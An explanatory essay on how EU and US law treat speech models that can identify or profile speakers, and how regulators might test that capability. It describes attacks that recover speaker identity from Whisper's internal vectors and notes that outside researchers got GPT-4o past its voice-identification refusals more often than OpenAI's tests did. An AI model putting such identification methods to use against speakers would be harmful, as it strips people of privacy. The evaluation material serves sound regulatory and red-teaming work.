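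Under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. If the clinic bought a general voice assistant and set it to match anonymous messages with patients, the clinic would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The original provider must supply information and technical access unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

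### Three products

#### A dictation tool

The recording is personal data, so the tool's provider needs a lawful basis for processing it. The model's internal vectors may also be biometric data under the GDPR, but the biometric part of Article 9 doesn't apply because nobody processes them to identify the speaker. The health part may apply if the speech contains health information, for example when a doctor dictates notes about a patient.

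The transcription tool isn't high-risk under the AI Act because its provider intends it to produce text, even though probes can read gender or accent from Whisper's encoder. Even if the tool detected the speaker's accent to choose a better transcription model, it might not count as categorisation, because the Act's definition excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons.

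#### A meeting transcriber that labels speakers

Transcription software that labels voices "speaker 1" and "speaker 2" groups similar voices within one recording. It doesn't establish who anyone is or consult a reference database, so it doesn't perform remote identification under the AI Act. Whether it identifies people under Article 9 of the GDPR is more debatable. It computes data that distinguish each participant from the others, but those data exist only during the meeting if the provider deletes them afterwards.

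If the software instead replaces the labels with names by matching voices to stored samples, it is processing voices to identify people, so Article 9 applies and the company will usually need explicit consent. Under the AI Act, the result may depend on how the samples were obtained. The draft excludes from remote identification a smart-home lock that recognises residents who agreed to register their voices and who consciously present themselves at the door. Colleagues who enrolled themselves for a meeting tool are in a similar position. If the host uploaded clips of them without their knowledge, they would have taken no active part, and the software would look much more like remote identification.

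An extra feature in a speech system could be illegal. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists emotion recognition in workplaces among nine banned practices. A transcription system that also inferred from employees' voices who was bored or annoyed would fall under this ban unless it served a medical or safety purpose.

#### A general voice assistant that can guess accents

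Suppose the provider advertises the assistant for everyday help and language practice, and it tells a learner that her French sounds Canadian. The assistant has inferred something from her voice, but a regional accent in a foreign language is weak evidence of ethnic origin. This use is unlikely to be high-risk.

Other uses of the same assistant would have different legal consequences, although the model's accuracy would be the same in each case. If a letting agency used it to guess applicants' ethnic origin from their phone calls, the use would be high-risk, and the agency might take on the provider's duties because it had changed the assistant's purpose. Guessing applicants' race would break the ban. The Act's rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity, so someone who asked the assistant the same question at home out of curiosity would not be breaking them.

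If the assistant's provider markets it for every kind of work and never mentions biometric categorisation, the draft would treat that high-risk use as part of the intended purpose. Training the model to refuse questions that call for biometric categorisation would support the provider's claim that it doesn't intend this use, but the draft's test depends more on how the provider documents and presents the assistant than on how the model behaves.

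### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind voice assistants. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a summary last updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

Under Article 51, a model belongs to the top tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can also place a model in the tier based on factors such as its size, input types, benchmark results and number of users. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

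Speaker identification could count towards this classification, because sound is a kind of input and the Commission could treat tests of voice recognition as evidence of capability. But it would be unlikely to decide the classification, because the standard is how advanced the model is overall. A systemic risk must also come from the model's high-impact capabilities, spread at scale and have a significant effect on the EU market. That effect may come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Identifying strangers by voice across millions of conversations might qualify as harm to fundamental rights, though naming a few celebrities probably wouldn't.

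Once a model is in the tier for other reasons, its provider should consider identification as a possible risk. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for these providers lists four risks that they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Identification isn't on the list, but under the code, providers should also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

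The tier also fits voice poorly because the Act's capability rules cover models that are mediocre at recognising voices but leave out the best ones. ECAPA-TDNN, the dedicated speaker recogniser, matches voices far more accurately than GPT-4o, but it isn't a general-purpose model because it does only one thing. For the same reason, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models exclude a hypothetical model trained using 10²⁴ operations but only to transcribe speech.

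### A ban that depends on capability

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Among other changes, it banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break this ban without intending its system for that purpose. It is enough that two conditions hold:

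1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such output a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
2. The provider lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct misuse.

The ban shows that EU legislators can write a capability test into the Act when they want one, though the ban itself is unrelated to voices. The same wording for speaker identification would give different results for different products. GPT-4o named some public figures reproducibly from their voices without modification, so the argument would be about its safeguards, which worked far better in OpenAI's tests than in those by He and colleagues. Whisper can't name anyone until an engineer trains something on top of it, which its provider could reasonably call a significant modification.

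The new ban also leaves developers free to build the underlying capability. It applies to selling or using a system, and a user breaks it only by using the system to produce the banned material.

### When the rules apply

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were delayed, according to the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2026).

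| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans, including those on inferring race from a voice and on emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to inform people about biometric categorisation |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on generating intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
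| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

A system already on sale before 2 December 2027 need not meet the Annex III requirements until its design changes significantly. According to the Council's text, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same model. Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

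This matters for voice assistants because developers change them often. If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change, the exemption may last only a few months. If it doesn't, a company could keep selling an exempt product for years while the product got better at recognising voices. The GDPR has no such delay, and its Article 9 has applied since 2018.

### Illinois and the Federal Trade Commission

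The United States has no general federal law on biometric data. The best-known state law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, explicitly covers voiceprints, fingerprints, eye scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data.

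Individuals can sue under the Illinois law, and the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that they don't need to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits damages to one violation per person when a company repeatedly collects that person's data in the same way.

The statute doesn't define "voiceprint". It also covers "biometric information", which must be based on an identifier and "used to identify an individual", but it doesn't require a voiceprint itself to be used for that purpose. This makes it broader than Article 9 of the GDPR, at least on paper. However, it excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, so a patient who leaves a message with the clinic may have less protection than a customer ordering lunch.

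The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, issued a policy statement on biometric information in May 2023. Its definition included recordings of a person's voice, as well as data derived from a recording if someone could reasonably identify the person from that data. Whisper's vectors might meet this test even in a dictation tool.

In its policy statement, the FTC warned companies that they might break existing law by collecting biometric information secretly or without first assessing foreseeable harms to consumers. The statement didn't create duties for everyone who holds such data, and the FTC would still have to show that a particular practice was unfair or deceptive. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and doesn't bind the courts.

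### Suits over transcription and voice software

Several lawsuits concern whether ordinary speech software collects voiceprints or intercepts calls. When US judges decide whether to dismiss a case at an early stage, they assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. A refusal to dismiss therefore means that the alleged conduct could break the law if proved, but it doesn't establish what the software does.

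*Carpenter v. McDonald's* is the closest to a ruling on unintended identification. A customer sued over a voice assistant that took drive-through orders in Illinois, alleging that it extracted features such as pitch and volume to obtain details such as age, gender and accent. Although the assistant's purpose was to sell food, a federal judge declined in 2022 to dismiss his claim that McDonald's had collected voiceprints without consent. She found it reasonable to infer from his allegations that the system measured voices in this way, but noted that he was far from proving it.

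In 2024, a federal appeals court in California held in *Zellmer v. Meta* that the Illinois law covers only data capable of identifying someone. The plaintiff had never used Facebook, but Meta had computed "face signatures" from photographs that his friends uploaded. The court ruled for Meta because these signatures couldn't identify people who weren't users. The court decided the case on evidence, unlike *Carpenter*. The case concerned faces, and Illinois's own courts don't have to follow the ruling. If they did, a transcription company's liability might depend on whether anyone could use its stored embeddings to recognise a speaker later.

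Two more recent complaints are about meeting transcribers. In December 2025 an Illinois woman sued Fireflies.ai, alleging that, to label speakers, its meeting assistant collected voiceprints from participants, including people like her who had no account and had signed nothing. In August 2025 a California man sued Otter.ai, alleging that its notetaker recorded meetings without the consent of everyone present and that the company used the recordings to train its models. The first suit depends on whether labelling speakers requires a voiceprint. The second is mainly about interception, so a tool that kept no trace of the speaker's voice could face the same claim.

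Another interception case, *Ambriz v. Google*, did produce a ruling about capability. People who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued because Google's software transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the staff. Google argued that it was only a tool of those companies. In February 2025 a federal judge in California declined to dismiss the suit. She held that under the state's wiretapping law it was enough that Google was able to use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had. Other judges in California have required evidence that a company used the data.

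## Testing a system for identification capability

A regulator could test whether a speech system can identify people, instead of relying on the provider's account of what the system is for. The result would depend heavily on the design of the test. Whisper, for example, looks almost incapable of recognising speakers when a tester compares its internal vectors directly, but very good at it when the tester first trains a classifier on them.

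### Arguments for classifying by capability

A system's purpose can change while the model stays the same, as when a clinic starts using a general voice assistant to match anonymous messages with patients. Testing whether the model can identify speakers could reveal this risk before anyone decides to use the ability.

People also can't judge the risk themselves. The patient who leaves a ten-second message can't hear what a model could extract from it, and she can't check what the operator later does with the recording. In *Position*, a paper on software that estimates age from faces, Marshalkin (2026) points out that biometric data are sensitive however they are used, because people can't replace a compromised biometric, others can capture it without their consent, and it correlates with sensitive traits. He concludes that if a system can identify people, its purpose matters little to the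 privacy harm.

Another argument is that providers have an interest in a lenient classification. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses whichever way of measuring risk puts its system in the lowest class. A provider could collect little data about harm, observe no harm, and report its probability as zero. A capability test would prevent this only if the provider couldn't choose the test.

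### Arguments against

Most speech models might qualify as capable of identifying speakers. Trained classifiers can recognise speakers from the internal vectors of WavLM, HuBERT and Whisper, and developers build many ordinary products on such models. A high-risk class that included both live captions and police voice matching would burden useful tools without helping regulators find the dangerous ones. Marshalkin similarly argues that companies may be slower to deploy age checks for child protection if the law treats them as biometric identification.

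Harm also depends on how a system is used. In July 2025 the French data protection authority, CNIL, rejected cameras that estimated the age of everyone entering a tobacco shop, even though they processed the images locally and stored nothing. In its 2022 guidance, CNIL had accepted online facial age estimation if users consented and the processing was local. A capability test could give the same result in both cases, although only the shop's customers had no choice. Gasiola and colleagues argue that legislators already weighed possible harm against a system's legitimate purpose and the burden of regulating it when they set the AI Act's risk classes.

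Marshalkin also objects to counting abilities that someone could add by further training. He argues that if a model's vectors were biometric data because an engineer could train a face recogniser on them, the original photographs would be too, and no regulator accepts that. The objection is weaker for speech, since the European Data Protection Board has described voice data as inherently biometric. A company might also delete its recordings but keep the vectors for analysis, believing that they don't identify anyone.

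### A capability test on face age estimators

Marshalkin tested 14 image models, including age estimators, the face recogniser ArcFace and several general vision models. He discloses in the paper that he works for Sumsub, an identity-verification company that developed two of the models. Sumsub could benefit if regulators decided that age estimation doesn't involve biometric data. But the results weren't especially favourable to the company, because its age estimator retained more information about identity than any other age estimator in the study.

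For each pair of photographs, Marshalkin averaged each image's vectors from one layer of the model and compared the two averages by cosine similarity. He set the threshold so that 1% of pairs of different people matched, then counted how many pairs of the same person fell below it. He repeated this for several layers and reported the best one.

He used three benchmarks. LFW contains everyday photographs, AgeDB-30 pairs photographs taken up to 30 years apart, and CFP-FP pairs a frontal view with a profile. In a second experiment, he trained a probe on each frozen model, using the labelled faces that ArcFace was trained on. The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs missed.

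| Model | LFW, no probe | LFW, with probe | AgeDB-30, with probe | CFP-FP, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumsub's age estimator | 27% | 2% | 67% | 28% |
| Age and gender ViT | 67% | 10% | 92% | 54% |
| SSR-Net, a small age estimator | 95% | 81% | 98% | 96% |
| ImageNet object classifier | 76% | 9% | 88% | 56% |
| ArcFace (no probe needed) | 0.23% | – | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Marshalkin compared these errors with standards for checking identity. The US standards institute NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 and recommends missing fewer than 5% of true matches. The FIDO Alliance, which certifies consumer devices, sets similar limits. The EU's border system may make one false match in 2,000 but must miss fewer than 1% of true matches. At NIST's false-match rate, the age estimators missed 64% or more of the true matches on LFW, even without the harder photographs. Marshalkin concludes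 that such models can't identify individuals and perform at or near chance.

That conclusion fits SSR-Net but not Sumsub's estimator. At a false-match rate of 1%, random guessing would miss 99% of the true matches, while Sumsub's estimator missed 27%. If the clinic had photographs of its 4,000 patients and these rates held, the estimator would have a 73% chance of putting the right patient on a list with about 40 others. With the probe, the chance would rise to 98%. Some of the estimator's ability may come from age and sex, since two random people often differ in both.

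The standards are also a questionable test of capability. At NIST's false-match rate, even ArcFace missed 5.3% of true matches on AgeDB-30 and 5.5% on CFP-FP, slightly more than the recommended maximum. Failing the standard on those benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a model can't identify people. The standards are meant to establish whether a system is reliable enough to check a traveller's identity or unlock a phone, but a much less reliable system may be enough for a stalker.

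Marshalkin argues that adding a probe creates a new face recogniser, so the second experiment measures what the features contain, not what the age estimator does. This distinction is reasonable for a company that discards the vectors after each photograph, but less reassuring for a model that anyone can download.

### Why speech models need their own tests

Marshalkin limits his claim to the kinds of model he tested, and notes that an age estimator built on a frozen face recogniser would retain information about identity. Some audio language models are closer to that exception because their developers trained them on speaker recognition. The probing studies found that models trained only to transcribe also keep much of the information about a speaker.

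The amount of evidence also differs. An age estimator may need only one photograph, whereas Kuzmin and colleagues note that a live dialogue model computes its internal vectors continuously while the user speaks. The model can therefore accumulate information about a voice over a whole conversation.

Marshalkin's main method, which compares vectors without training a probe, might also have found Whisper unable to identify speakers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Whisper-SV* that using Whisper's raw vectors for speaker verification gave an equal error rate (EER) of 44.4%, close to chance. Verification was far more accurate once they trained a network on Whisper's vectors.

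### One transcription model, several results

A tester can examine a system's normal output, ask it a direct question, train a probe on the frozen model, or fine-tune the model itself. The table shows how the choice of method affects the results for Whisper-large-v2. The last two figures come from *Whisper-PMFA* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Both studies used VoxCeleb1 for training and its standard test list for evaluation.

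| What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|
| Reads the transcript | Text only, without the voice |
| Asks who is speaking | No test possible, since Whisper doesn't answer questions |
| Compares the raw vectors | 44.4% EER |
| Trains a speaker-recognition network on one frozen layer | 2.9% EER |
| Trains a small adaptor on four frozen layers | 2.2% EER |
| Fine-tunes the model lightly, using LoRA | 1.6% EER |
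| Fine-tunes all the weights in the part of the model used | 1.4% EER |

Suppose a law classified a system as capable of identification if its EER was below 10%. Whisper would meet that definition in the last four of the seven rows. At an EER of 2.9%, an attacker comparing a message with 4,000 patients would have a 97% chance of keeping the right patient on a shortlist with about 117 others.

The small differences between the last rows may not come from access alone, because Zhao and colleagues added noise and echoes to their training recordings and Zhang and colleagues didn't. The large drop comes from training any network at all.

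These results don't show that Whisper supplies most of the ability. Zhang and colleagues trained ECAPA-TDNN, a full speaker recogniser with about 21 million parameters, on one frozen Whisper layer. When trained instead on ordinary filterbank features from the same recordings, ECAPA-TDNN had an error rate of 4.4%, or 3.0% with added noise and other alterations. Whisper's vectors therefore lowered the error rate by a third at most.

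Whisper's advantage disappeared with more training data. On VoxCeleb2, a larger collection, ECAPA-TDNN had an error rate of 0.9% using ordinary features, compared with 1.7% for the adaptor on Whisper. Whisper's vectors helped more when data were scarce, lowering the error rate from 11.5% to 8.5% with about 25 hours of speech from 50 speakers of Indian languages.

A capability test should compare what an attacker can do with the system and without it. An attacker who has the recordings and plenty of labelled speech gains little from Whisper. But one who has only the stored vectors is limited to the information in them, so a company that keeps them creates a risk even if Whisper adds little to ordinary speaker recognition.

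Testers can question an audio language model directly, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. The table also leaves out some forms of access. In federated learning, for example, devices share updates to a model instead of their users' recordings. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) tested an attack in this setting that inferred accent and age with 80–100% accuracy across three transcription models, including Whisper, although each test only required choosing between two groups. Testing only the finished model could miss this leak.

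### Candidates, recordings and attackers

#### The number of candidates

Identification gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, define correctness as the share of people an attacker identifies correctly. In the simplest case, the attacker knows some facts about a person and guesses among everyone who shares them. Correctness is then

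κ = (1/n) Σ 1/|S(x)|

where n is the number of people and S(x) is the group of people who share person x's known facts. If three people share the same facts, each has a one-in-three chance of being the attacker's guess.

The researchers use tests on small groups to estimate how much the known facts vary on average and how common rare combinations are. From these estimates, they forecast what share of people an attack would correctly identify in larger groups. In one example, an attack that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000.

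Some methods lose accuracy faster than others as the number of candidates grows. Rocher and colleagues forecast that one face recogniser could identify 62% of people from a single photograph even if everyone on Earth were a candidate. A method for recognising authors did well in small groups, but its accuracy fell rapidly beyond 100 to 1,000 people. The forecasts for machine-learning methods were typically off by about 10 percentage points when the full group was ten times the size of the test group. None of those methods used voices, so researchers would first need to check that the forecasts work for speech.

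*What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* illustrates the problem with very small tests. It used 100 clips from three men and two women. An attacker who recognised only the speaker's sex and then guessed among the speakers of that sex would be right 40% of the time, twice the rate of random guessing. The clinic would need results from a test in which the number of speakers was closer to its 4,000 patients.

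The NIST study *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an attacker's top 50 candidates included the right person. For the weakest system tested, this happened 45% of the time. Interpreting such a score requires knowing the total number of candidates, because a random list of 50 would include the right person half the time if there were 100 candidates, but only 1.25% of the time if there were 4,000.

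#### The length and source of the recordings

The test recordings should be as long as those the system will hold. Two-second clips might be suitable for testing a device that only receives short commands such as "lights off", but they would understate the risk from a dictation tool that a doctor uses for hours each week. The test should also vary how much speech the attacker already has from each known person.

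Each person's recordings should come from different days and devices, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising the room. Glazer and colleagues could tell noisy recordings from clean ones with 90.0% accuracy by probing Whisper's encoder.

#### The attacker's resources

Testers also have to specify what the attacker has access to, as Miao and colleagues do in the VoicePrivacy 2026 rules. For a capability test, this would need to include labelled recordings and computing power, since Whisper's results depended so much on training. Rocher and colleagues recommend considering both weak and strong attackers. The clinic's receptionist, for example, poses a different risk from a company with its own speech engineers.

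### Setting the pass mark

The VoicePrivacy pass marks go up to an EER of 40%, while identity-checking standards allow only low error rates. In the wide range between them, a system is too unreliable for a bank but still useful to someone trying to find a person. The 2026 attacker's results on the anonymiser B3 fall in this range.

Showing that a system meets a strict limit on false matches takes a large test. If the system makes no false matches on n independent pairs of different people, the tester can be 95% confident that its false match rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would therefore take around 30,000 pairs. The face recognition benchmark LFW has only 3,000. The 2026 VoicePrivacy test has 40,807 pairs of different speakers, but they aren't independent because they come from only a few dozen people.

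The pass mark also depends on what counts as an event. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a harm can be very unlikely in one interaction and still likely over a year. If an assistant wrongly revealed a speaker's name in one conversation out of 100,000, it would do so about 100 times a year across ten million annual conversations. They recommend reporting risk under several definitions, which would make it harder for a provider to choose the one that makes its system look safest.

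Rocher and colleagues conclude that a risk exists when the success rate is high under realistic conditions. They don't conclude from a low rate that the data are safe, because an average can hide the people most at risk.

### How long a result remains valid

A pass applies only to the attackers tested. Better attackers greatly reduced the scores of the leading 2024 anonymisers, and they can also change the class of a system that has not itself changed. Kim and colleagues' live anonymiser, LiveAnon, passed the 30% mark under the 2024 test but missed the 20% mark under the 2026 test.

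A regulator should attach a date and a specified type of attacker to any finding that a system can't identify people. The provider would need to retest when it changed the model, when researchers published a much better attack, or after a fixed period. A finding that the system can identify people wouldn't need to expire while the model stayed the same, since the attack would still work.

The VoicePrivacy organisers use two kinds of testing that regulators could copy. In the main challenge, developers run a standard attacker on their own systems, using scripts they may not alter, and submit the disguised speech so that the organisers can verify the scores. This makes results comparable, but developers know in advance which attacker they must beat. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* describes the other kind, in which outside teams design their own attacks on finished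 systems. The 2026 organisers are also collecting disguised Mandarin and Japanese speech for future attacks.

Independent testing is harder when a company keeps its model private. Outsiders can ask a commercial assistant questions, but they can't train a probe without access to the model's vectors. A regulator could require the company to give approved testers access, or to run the testers' code on the company's computers.

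### Comparison with tests of frontier models

Developers of the most advanced AI models face a similar problem when they test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required testers to assume that attackers might bypass safeguards or steal the model, and so to test versions without safety training. Anthropic also committed to a new assessment after a large increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should match the effort of realistic attackers and, in most cases, involve independent evaluators.

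The same approach would suit voice models. Testers would test an assistant with its refusals removed and retest it when fine-tuning methods improved. If the refusals were left in place, the results would depend on the prompt, as shown by the large gap between OpenAI's results and those of outside researchers in tests of GPT-4o's refusals.

Voice identification is easier to measure than many frontier risks because a speaker-matching test has known right answers and can use public recordings. By contrast, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, judged that a protein-design model could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier. They relied on the model's documentation and their own judgement, and did not measure the effect.

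Applying the full frontier process to speech would be excessive, though. Frontier frameworks cover a few very expensive models, while thousands of products contain speech models, many of them from small companies.

Dedicated speaker recognisers fall outside the EU's capability rules for general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues found that ESM3, the protein model, probably does too, because the Commission says in its guidelines that it expects a general-purpose model to generate language. They propose, among other things, letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if it isn't general-purpose. This would remove one obstacle to covering dedicated speaker recognisers, but the Commission would still have to show that they posed a risk on the scale of the EU market.

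### Combining capability, access and use

A combined rule would be based on whether a system can identify people, who has access to that ability, and what the operator does with it. The table shows how the rule might apply to four cases.

| Case | Who can reach the ability | Possible duties |
|---|---|---|
| A dictation service that keeps its model private | The provider's engineers | Delete the vectors after use and restrict staff access |
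| A transcription model that anyone can download | Anyone able to train a classifier | Publish the results of a capability test |
| An assistant that can match or name voices when asked | Every user | Test the safeguards independently and retest them |
| Any of these systems set to match callers with patients | The operator | Meet the full high-risk requirements |

Under this rule, most speech tools would have only light duties, even though a classifier could be trained to recognise speakers from their vectors. Whether a system faced the heaviest requirements would still depend on how it was used. The rule would have some precedent, because the EU's 2026 ban on generating intimate images without consent already takes both capability and safeguards into account.

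Regulators could also save effort by testing the most serious cases first. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which means assessing how bad a harm would be before estimating its probability. Regulators would then test a system that holds recordings of patients or asylum seekers before one that transcribes podcasts.

Access is the hardest part to define because it can change quickly. A company can release a model it previously kept private, and nobody can recall the copies. Marshalkin proposes that regulators look at what data leave a system and whether the operator stores them. Auditors could check this, but an operator might start storing vectors by changing one setting. Changes in access should therefore also trigger a new classification.

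Restricting models that are already public would achieve little, because dedicated speaker recognisers are also freely available and often more accurate. Publishing test results would be more useful. Marshalkin recommends that developers report identification tests and say whether a system stores embeddings, which would help the clinic choose a supplier.

The combined rule would require three judgements, whereas the current high-risk rules depend mainly on purpose. Making all three could be expensive for small companies, but shared tests would reduce the cost. Many products use the same few encoders, so one independent test of Whisper could cover every product that uses it unchanged. Each company would then have to document only its own access controls and how it uses the model.
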